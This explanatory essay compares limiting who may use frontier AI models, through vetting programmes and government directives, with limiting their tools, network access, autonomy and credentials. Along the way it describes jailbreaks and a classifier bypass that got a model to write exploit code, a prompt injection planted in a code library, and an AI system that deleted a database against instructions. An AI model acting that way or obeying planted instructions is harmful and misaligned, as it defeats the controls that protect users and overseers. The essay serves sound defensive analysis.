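# Restricting who can use a frontier AI model versus restricting what the model can do

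## What a decision to release a model covers

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The company that trains one must make a release decision, which covers who gets the model, in what form, with which safeguards and on what conditions. A developer worried about what a model could do may impose a user restriction, which limits access to people or organisations it has checked. It may also impose an affordance restriction, which withholds tools, internet access, autonomy or permission to run code from the model, whoever the user is. Some releases combine the two, but a developer can impose either one alone.

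In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that the usual dispute over "open" and "closed" models merges two decisions: how capable a system may become, and who may obtain a given capability. A developer that has settled both must still decide what the software and machines around the model will let it do when a customer uses it.

### The parts of a deployed system

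A language model consists of its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training that a computer uses to generate text from the text it is given. Anyone who has the weights file can copy it, alter it and pass it on. But Shevlane stressed in *Structured Access* (2022) that people can also use a model without having the file, which allows their access to be limited to certain uses.

OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest public models in this second way, through an API (application programming interface). The customer's program sends text to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the output. While the weights stay on those servers, the developer can monitor use, slow a customer's access, change the safeguards or close an account. According to Toh and Jain, the developer loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. They also cite an experiment in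 which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with downloadable weights, for less than $200 of computing. A leak has the same effect as publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

Scaffolding, also called a harness, is software that connects a model to things outside its exchange of text with the customer, such as files, web pages and email accounts. It runs the model in a loop, carries out its tool calls and stores its notes. A tool is any program or service that the scaffolding offers the model, such as a web browser, a command line or a customer database. An agent is a model running in scaffolding that lets it take many steps towards a goal, and a run is one attempt at a task, from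 start to stop. Autonomy is how long and how far the agent may act without a human approving its steps. Toh and Jain grade autonomy from 0, for a system that only responds to direct prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start further agents or modify its own deployment. Many agents work inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep their actions from reaching other systems.

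Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, distinguishes the platform from the harness. The platform is the channel through which an agent reaches its users, such as an API, and it affects who gets access. The harness determines how a model's output becomes an action. Liu treats approval of a model and approval of the whole system as separate matters. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) reserves "harness" for an agent's instructions and guardrails, and treats tools and environment as separate parts. It similarly warns that an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

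### One tool call

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to remind a customer about an unpaid invoice. *How tool use works* and *Handle tool calls*, two pages of Anthropic's developer documentation, explain how Claude models use tools. For the clerk's request, the process works as follows.

1. The scaffolding sends the clerk's message to the API together with a list of available tools. For each tool the list gives a name and the form its inputs must take. One of the tools here is called "send_email".
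2. The model writes a request. It contains an identifier, the name of the tool and the inputs, in this case an address and the text of the reminder. Then the model stops. No email has gone out.
3. A program outside the model reads the request and decides whether to carry it out. It may do so at once, refuse, or wait for the clerk's approval.
4. If the program goes ahead, it sends the email. The result, or an error message, goes back to the model under the same identifier.
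5. The model continues with the whole conversation so far as its input, and either requests another tool or writes a final answer.

According to Anthropic's documentation, "The model never runs anything on its own." A limit on actions can therefore apply between the model's request for an action and its execution. Liu treats this point as a separate layer of the harness, made up of approval gates, lists of allowed and forbidden actions, and the choice of sandbox.

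Anthropic runs a few tools on its own servers, including web search and code execution, but the customer's software executes most tool calls. For these calls, the model receives only the customer's description of the tool and the result the customer's program returns, not the program's code. A tool named "run_test" might run a test in a sealed sandbox or on a hospital's live server, and the model's request could look the same in either case.

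### Affordances and permissions

The email account in this example is an affordance, and the rule that the clerk must approve each message is part of the agent's permissions. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines an affordance as a resource or channel through which a system can affect the world, and a permission as an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way. A system with access to a social media site may have permission to read posts but not to publish them. A system may also have permission to publish but no access to the site, in which case the permission has no effect.

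Their framework has one more element, the deployment context, which combines what a system is used for with the setting in which it runs. A system that scans and transliterates old documents for an army carries a different risk from one that helps aim the army's weapons, though both are in a military setting.

Stix and colleagues focus on these outward features because researchers do not yet agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of human control, or at what level. Without waiting for that agreement, whoever deploys a system can ask whether the task needs a given affordance, consider every action it would make possible, and limit permissions to the minimum the task requires, a rule known in computer security as least privilege. These limits make the system less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen both affordances and permissions over time.

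Telling a model not to do something is a weaker limit than withholding permission. The *Playbook* describes a case in which an AI system deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. Those instructions were just more text for the model to process. Evidently nothing outside the model prevented the deletion, as read-only access to the database would have. Anthropic's products let users set permissions for each action. For example, a user can always allow Claude to read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation.

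### What a model can do and what its surroundings let it do

Apollo's framework builds on the organisation's earlier paper, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024), which divides capabilities into three nested sets. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. For example, a model may be capable of browsing the web in the absolute sense but unable to do so now because nobody has connected it to the internet.

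Reachable capabilities, the set in between, also include whatever the system could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position. The paper gives the example of GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could find an online calculator by browsing the web. It also describes a highly capable model that can only talk to researchers through a terminal, but might manipulate them into giving it internet access. Such a model would have dangerously large reachable capabilities even though its contextual capabilities were small.

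New affordances leave absolute capabilities unchanged but enlarge the other two sets. Scaffolding can change results a great deal without any change to the weights. Liu cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5 went from 48.1% to 95.1% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, when it ran in an iterative agent loop. It thereby outscored the newer GPT-4 working without examples or a loop. Both models are old now, but the result shows why testing a model in one harness may be a poor guide to its performance in another. Sharkey and colleagues foresaw that users might add their own scaffolding after release, and they recommend auditing any proposed change to a system's affordances.

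They also include a system's guardrails and the number of people it reaches among the factors that determine its affordances. This grouping is reasonable for an auditor, who wants to catch every change that raises risk, but it is too broad for comparing limits on who can use a model with limits on what the model can do. A company can change either one separately. For example, it can double its customers without giving the model any new tools, or connect the model to the internet for only one customer.

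### Two separate choices

Restricting who can use a model has a longer history than restricting what it can do. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model in four sizes, and published only the smallest. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that the company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI published the larger versions in steps, in what was called a "staged release". It published the last one nine months after the smallest, having found minimal evidence of misuse. Four research organisations studied the model as partners. OpenAI gave partners the model under a legal agreement, a secure interface for sampling text from the larger versions, or both.

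In the 2022 paper, Shevlane used "structured access" to mean controlled use at arm's length. GPT-2 did not count, because OpenAI had no control over what people did with the published weights. GPT-3, which approved users reached through an API, was the better early example. Shevlane's "use controls" covered both who could use a system and which capabilities it offered, and there was less reason to separate the two for a model that returned only text. Vetted access, which companies also call trusted access, continues this approach today. It lets people use a model, often with fewer safeguards, after checks on identity, purpose or security.

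Agents make the separation necessary. The table crosses the number of users with the breadth of affordances.

| | Narrow affordances | Broad affordances |
|---|---|---|
| **Few users** | Research partners sample text from a larger GPT-2 model through a secure interface | A vetted security firm runs a restricted model in its own agent software, with a command line and an internet connection |
| **Many users** | A public chatbot answers questions and has no tools | A coding agent on general sale edits files and runs commands on its customers' computers |

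The rows differ in how many people can use the model, and the columns differ in how much a single run can affect. One run of the security firm's model may have a far wider effect than a million conversations with the chatbot could, even though limiting the model to a few customers looks cautious.

### Safeguards, misuse and misalignment

Safeguards, another separate setting, consist of refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down certain requests, and classifiers, which automatically block certain kinds of request or output. They limit what a model will agree to do but usually leave the underlying ability intact. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, which usually refused to write harmful content but would produce it after a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round the refusal. Without tools, even a model that has no safeguards can only explain an attack, not launch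 one. If a model has access to a command line, it can wipe a disk while carrying out an innocent request, even with every safeguard on, because the request contains nothing to refuse.

Misuse is harm that a user intends and the model helps cause. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. The adversary is a person, and the model may be doing exactly what that person wants. The paper lists restricting a dangerous model to vetted users and uses as one defence, alongside refusal training, monitoring and protecting the weights from theft.

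Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against the intentions of its developer or user, and it can occur without a malicious user. Shah and colleagues use the term only when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, though they interpret "knowingly" very broadly and do not require the system to attempt concealment. Under their definition, an agent that overloads a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance has made a mistake and is not misaligned. They propose better training to prevent misalignment. In case that fails, they also propose monitoring and access controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although alignment need not do so in principle.

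## Limiting who may use a model

A company often cannot tell a user's intent from the request alone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". The owner of a program may ask this to repair it, while someone who has stolen a copy may ask it to prepare to break into the computers that run the program. A filter strict enough to stop the thief will also stop the owner, unless the company can tell which of them is asking.

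OpenAI and Anthropic ask people who do sensitive work to identify themselves first. The largest programmes are for cybersecurity, though Anthropic runs a similar one for life scientists.

### The main programmes in 2026

OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for security work. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer obstacles, and OpenAI offered a limited set of organisations more permissive models. In April it added further tiers. People who passed the strictest checks could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refused less often, and the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets access. However, OpenAI was relaxing refusals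 and filters, not limits on tools or internet access.

Anthropic began with a much shorter list. On 7 April it launched Project Glasswing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*), which gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered this model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the first group at roughly 50 partners. On 2 June the company added about 150 more, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. The new partners included Samsung, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*, which cites the Financial Times.

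Anthropic chose these partners largely for what they protect. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion measures the benefit of giving a partner access, but not how safely the partner would handle the model. New partners also had to meet security requirements before they got access. The benefits seem to have been large. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July.

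Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic announced on 6 October that it was combining the two into one programme with three tiers. Glasswing members move to the top tier and need no new approval for the models they already use.

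Two months earlier, on 10 August, OpenAI had reorganised its own programme into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue, the recommended starting point for most defenders, offers the company's general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to defensive work. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for cybersecurity. On 5 November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates "Critical", the level above "High" on its scale of dangerous capability. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only select Red customers got it at first and that OpenAI planned to extend it to all Red customers within weeks. In late November OpenAI still required separate approval for it.

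As of December, both companies admit far more users than they did in spring. In April only about 50 organisations could officially use a Mythos model. Now an independent researcher with a paid Claude plan can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the newest version, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. But the researcher would start at the lowest tier, where many of the filters remain.

### From application to withdrawal

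Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* shows how vetting works in practice. Its tiers refer to penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and to exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

| Tier | Main work it permits | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense Access** | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
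| **Red Team Access** | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| **Specialized Access** | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

The first check is on identity. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one of its administrators must submit the application.

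Applicants must then give evidence of their purpose. For Defense Access, they need only describe their security work. Red Team Access requires more proof, which depends on the kind of applicant. An established testing firm can point to a professional accreditation or to public credit for a recently discovered vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

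An honest applicant with good evidence may still fail. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an organisation's legal environment as one ground for refusal, because someone might divert the organisation's access or compel it to hand that access over. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

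Anyone who steals a vetted user's login gains that user's access, so approved accounts must also meet security requirements. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and limits the life of API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software, to seven days. From 15 December it will ban API keys and require authentication that resists fake login pages. The higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and controls on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic's software enforces some of these requirements by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply. For others, such as background checks, the organisation attests that it has them in place.

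OpenAI uses similar measures. Since 1 September it has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, small physical devices that confirm a login. By default, an organisation's API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

In most of these products, an approval has no effect until an administrator assigns it to particular people or projects. At the two higher Anthropic tiers, the administrator may add only members of the team named in the application. An organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. In Codex, OpenAI's coding application, even approved users must switch Daybreak on, and requests sent while it is off get the standard refusals.

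Anthropic then requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days, though organisations already exempt from data retention may keep their exemption for now. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service cannot join the programme, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags.

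Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Closing an account is technically simple, but someone has to notice the misuse first, and an attack may take less time than reviewing a flagged conversation.

### Fewer safeguards in exchange

Users accept vetting because it gives them access to a less guarded model. The clearest example is Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. The current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are related in the same way. Where Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists different test scores for the two, it attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards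 intervened.

When one of Fable's classifiers blocks a request, the user may get an answer from an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards* reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. The public release depended heavily on these filters. A week before the release, on 2 June, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone.

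In a test of Claude Opus 5.5, the model completed far more cyber challenges under the safeguards for accounts with greater access. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, reports that Anthropic tested the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 challenges that require planning and carrying out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model attempted each challenge five times under each tier's safeguards. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

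OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced work, such as building exploit chains or bypassing a login. The results show that changing an account's settings removes the filters but leaves trained refusals in place.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
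| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the figure hardly changed because the model itself still refused. OpenAI had to train another model to reach 95%. The test covers only the most sensitive requests, so it probably understates how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work, which the filters had also blocked.

Blue users do not always get a looser version of the newest model. In late November, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several older models, but GPT-6.2 Astra kept its standard safeguards for everyone without Red approval. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use downloadable models with the guardrails removed.

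A company reported to have "restricted" a model may have made two changes with opposite effects on risk. Fewer people can use the model, but it will do more for each of them. Whether total risk falls depends on how well the vetting works and how much harm the missing safeguards would have prevented. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". It also recommends that Daybreak customers use isolated environments and monitoring, but the tiers mainly determine which requests a model will accept, not which tools it gets.

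### Customers of vetted firms

Many security companies have clients who may want the benefits of a restricted model without being vetted themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) proposes serving them through products that run Mythos in the background and return only a suggested patch or a security alert. The company considers direct access the riskiest kind because a malicious user can try to steer the model, whereas the user of such a product has no way to ask for an exploit. Anthropic's own code scanner, Claude Security, is one such product.

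By default, approval under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers only work on an organisation's own code and systems. A firm that wants to serve clients must apply again for each service. Anthropic accepts applications for "managed services", in which the firm's staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It also accepts applications for some defensive products whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. It does not yet accept any product that lets customers write their own prompts. Anthropic may expel a member who serves customers without approval.

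OpenAI similarly forbids ordinary Daybreak members from reselling their access or using it in anything customer-facing. It runs a separate partner programme for those uses. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, companies such as IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco may build the models into security products and services.

These arrangements keep people outside the vetted organisations from prompting the model, but they also make the number of vetted organisations a poorer guide to how widely the model is used, because a single approved firm may run it on the systems of hundreds of clients.

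### When a government chooses the users

In June 2026 the US government twice affected who could use a new model. Early that month, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary pre-release review, lasting up to 30 days, of advanced models' national security risks. The review framework was still unfinished when the government acted.

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users. Vetting for the Glasswing programme did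 not help, because it selected organisations, and an approved American company may employ people of many nationalities.

The directive cited national security without giving details. Fortune (2026) reports that officials feared users could bypass the models' guardrails. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The concern is understandable, because if members of the public could switch off Fable's safeguards by clever prompting, they would have something close to Mythos without any vetting.

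Anthropic replied that this had not happened. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. The company said the bypass was narrow and exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. It also objected to the procedure, saying that it supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by law. It argued that the standard applied in this case would halt new releases across the industry if it were applied to everyone.

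Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but outside experts agreed with much of it. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026) reports that dozens of cybersecurity leaders questioned the government's concerns. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. Stamos says in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action.

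On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners". It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The dispute over who could use the models therefore ended with the nationality rule removed and a tighter filter on one of the models.

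On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. It had briefed officials on the model's abilities and limited the release at their request. The New Indian Express reports that OpenAI told the authorities who the customers were. All of them were based in the United States, but their employees abroad could use the model too. This rule was much looser than the one Anthropic had faced two weeks earlier, and far easier to apply, because OpenAI only had to know which organisation an account belonged to.

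OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of government approval a lasting practice. It said that such a process keeps the best tools from the developers, companies and cyber defenders who need them, and that it accepted the preview as a short-term step towards wider release. The company also said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, but acknowledged that there could be unforeseen risks, especially if someone combined the model with other tools. A list of 20 approved customers does little about that risk, because it doesn't specify what those customers may connect to the model.

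### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

The best-known failure of a user restriction came on the first day of Project Glasswing, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to the model that day. They got in partly because one of them was a contractor for Anthropic, and partly by using leaked information about the company's practices. They had reportedly used the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

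If that account is right, the access came through one of Anthropic's suppliers, and stricter vetting of the Glasswing partners would not have prevented it. A developer's staff and contractors can also reach a model, so vetting only customers does not cover everyone with access.

The customers are a weak point too, because each one can have many people using the model. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of employees at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview, which made a leak almost inevitable. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but offered no direct evidence. When Anthropic expanded the programme in June, Kevin Kirkwood, the chief information security officer of the security company Exabeam, warned SC Media that adding partners would make access harder to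 control and increase the damage if the controls failed.

Some of the present rules address this problem. The caps of 75 and 25 users keep the two higher tiers small, and requiring users to belong to a team named in advance makes it harder for access to spread through a company. Defense Access, by contrast, has no user limit by default, and on Anthropic's Team plan a single approval covers every user in the organisation. Its other filters therefore matter more than they would if only a few specialists could log in.

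Vetting users cannot stop other developers from building an equally capable model. In June Anthropic expected many of them to have one within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release it without safeguards against misuse. It described Glasswing as a way to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before that happened. On this view, restricting who can use a model can be worthwhile even if the restriction eventually fails, as long as defenders use the delay to repair flaws. But the outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview in April did so on the same day as the partners, so defenders had no head start over them.

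## Limiting a model's tools, internet access and autonomy

A company can limit which tools a model has, which network addresses it can reach, how long it may work without approval, and what its credentials let it read or change. Unlike vetting, which determines who can send requests, these limits apply to every request, whether it comes from an approved engineer, someone with a stolen login or an unvetted customer. Each limit also prevents some useful work, and it restrains a dishonest user only if that user cannot switch it off.

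### Which tools the model has

Whoever writes the scaffolding decides which tools to offer, and the program that carries out tool calls enforces the choice. A model may still request a tool it wasn't offered, but that program won't run it. For finer limits, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends checking whether the current step needs the tool, which inputs the tool should accept, how much of the result the model should see, and how much authority an agent may pass to a helper agent.

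The clerk's agent described earlier had a "send_email" tool that took any address and any text. The company could replace it with a "send_reminder" tool that takes only an invoice number, looks up the customer's address and sends a standard message. The agent could then no longer email the customer list to a stranger, even if someone persuaded it to try. But it also couldn't copy in the customer's accountant or answer a question about the bill.

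Limiting an agent to a short list of tools can have little benefit if one of them is general-purpose. An agent with a command line and an internet connection can send email without an email tool by writing a few lines of code. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), agents often choose a more privileged tool when a less privileged one would do. This is a good reason to leave the more privileged tool off the list, but a coding agent without a command line cannot run tests on its own work.

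### Which addresses it can reach

A network limit is usually a list of permitted addresses, and a firewall or the computer hosting the sandbox blocks everything else. According to OpenAI's *Codex security guide*, the company's coding agent Codex starts with network access off and can edit files only in the current workspace. OpenAI runs the cloud version in isolated containers that it manages. Each container has internet access during a setup phase, before the agent starts, so that it can download software the project depends on. Users can then give the agent access to particular domains if the task requires it.

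An agent without a network connection cannot send stolen data to anyone or attack another company's computers. It also cannot pick up a prompt injection from a web page. A prompt injection is text that someone plants in material an agent will read, hoping the agent will treat it as instructions. However, an agent without a connection also cannot look up current documentation or install a library it finds it needs partway through a task.

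Letting an agent reach a few internet addresses restores some of the usefulness it loses offline, but the agent can leak data through any address that accepts uploads. For example, an agent that can post to a public code-sharing site can publish its employer's secrets there. Network limits also don't protect files inside the sandbox, which the agent can delete without a connection.

### How long it may act without approval

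An approval rule makes the scaffolding pause before certain actions until a person approves them. This matters most for irreversible actions, such as making a payment or deleting the only backup. Waiting for approval slows the agent down, and an agent that must stop before every file edit cannot work unattended overnight.

Frequent prompts also make approval less meaningful. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, cite research on earlier software showing that people who faced too many prompts tended to grant too many permissions.

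Software can make some of these decisions for the user. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems and proposals, published from 2024 to 2026, that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Twelve enforce the user's rules without relying on an AI model's judgement. In most of these, ordinary code checks each action, and in three the user decides. Many of the others have a model judge the actions or write the code that checks them, and a prompt injection may fool that model too.

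Eleven of the 21 systems express their rules precisely enough for mathematical analysis, but none includes a proof that the software enforcing those rules works correctly. Twelve are designed to save users effort, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the task. No system fully combines low effort, formally defined rules and enforcement without AI, although the researchers think this is achievable. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

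Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without requesting approval. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder, although new sessions started without that access.

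The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking the user, even though the setting was "Needs approval". The technical record marked the action as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner concluded that an AI reviewer sometimes decides for the user, who can prevent this only by blocking the tool altogether. Codex also has an AI reviewer, but it is off by default and users can see the switch. An unwanted draft does little harm, but anyone who relies on an approval setting needs to know whether a person or a model gives the approval, and these products did not always make that clear.

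### What its credentials allow

A credential is a password, key or token that gives an agent rights in another system. It can cover one database or all of them, allow changes or only reading, and last for an hour or a year. The system that receives the agent's request enforces these limits, even if the model has ignored its instructions and the scaffolding has passed the request along. Narrow credentials are therefore more dependable than most other limits, at least where the receiving system supports them.

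Permissions limited to what a task requires are rare in practice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting service GitHub, 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed. It also cites one vendor's finding that accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. Excess permissions often remain because the people and programs that hold them rarely use them, so they cause no visible trouble. An agent that inherits these permissions might use them.

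### Least privilege in a code scanner

*SkillScope* (2026) applies least privilege to each task separately, granting only what that task requires, because an action that is legitimate for one task may be excessive for another.

Suppose a company wants an agent to scan the code of its online shop every night and report any vulnerabilities. The code is in a repository, which stores a project's files and their history. The company could set up the agent in either of these ways.

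| Limit | Broad rights | Minimal rights | What the minimal version gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tools** | A command line on an engineer's computer | Tools that read and search files, and one that submits a report | Running the code to confirm a flaw |
| **Network** | The whole internet | The code server and the model's API | Looking up newly published vulnerabilities |
| **Autonomy** | Works until it considers the job finished and installs its own fixes | Stops after two hours, and an engineer reviews the report | Having repairs in place by morning |
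| **Credentials** | The engineer's own token, which can change every repository | A token that can only read the shop's repository and expires after the scan | Tracing a flaw into code stored elsewhere |

Suppose an attacker has planted a comment in an outside library the shop uses, with instructions for any AI agent that reads it to collect passwords and send them to a certain web address. If the agent with broad rights obeys, it can search the engineer's computer, send off what it finds and then add a back door to every repository the company owns.

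The agent with minimal rights may be just as easy to fool. But it cannot reach the attacker's address or change any code, and the only passwords it can find are those left in the shop's repository. It could still write a misleading report, such as one that omits a serious flaw. No permission setting prevents that, because writing the report is the agent's job.

The limits also depend on one another. The agent could leak the shop's entire code with a read-only token if it had an open internet connection. If the network were closed but the token allowed changes, it could insert a back door that the company would later install on its own servers.

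The company can automate repairs without giving the scanner the right to change code. When an engineer accepts a finding, a separate agent can prepare a fix on a branch (a parallel version of the code), and the engineer can inspect the fix before adding it to the main version. Some commercial scanners already offer a similar choice. OX Security, for example, has one GitHub app that can only read code and another that can also propose fixes.

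A nightly scan is easy to restrict because the task never changes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* describes a harder case, an attack on a coding assistant connected to GitHub. A token that could only read one repository would have stopped the attack. But the user's next task, repairing a failing build, required permission to write code, and the task after that might have involved another repository. Someone must either adjust the permissions for every task or grant them all in advance.

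Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether software could make these adjustments, using 600 office tasks from a fictional company with six departments. The study weighted 15 possible permissions by risk. Limiting an agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted total, compared with granting all 15. Noyan then added a small language model that read each task description and predicted which permissions the task needed. Together, the two limits removed 84.4%.

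However, about 21% of the 100 tasks held back for testing lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that anything above 10% would be too high for practical use. The 84.4% also includes permissions that the system removed by mistake. When Claude Haiku 4.5 made the predictions instead of the small model, only 11% of tasks lost a needed permission, but 42% received at least one they didn't need, up from 23%.

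A missing permission makes a task fail or sends it to a person, while an unnecessary one gives a hijacked agent something to exploit. Noyan therefore favours being strict about the riskiest permissions. But an attacker who can alter the task description may be able to make the predictor grant extra permissions. Real companies' tasks may also be messier than these synthetic ones, so the results are better evidence of the trade-off than of the error rates a company should expect.

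### Who enforces the limits

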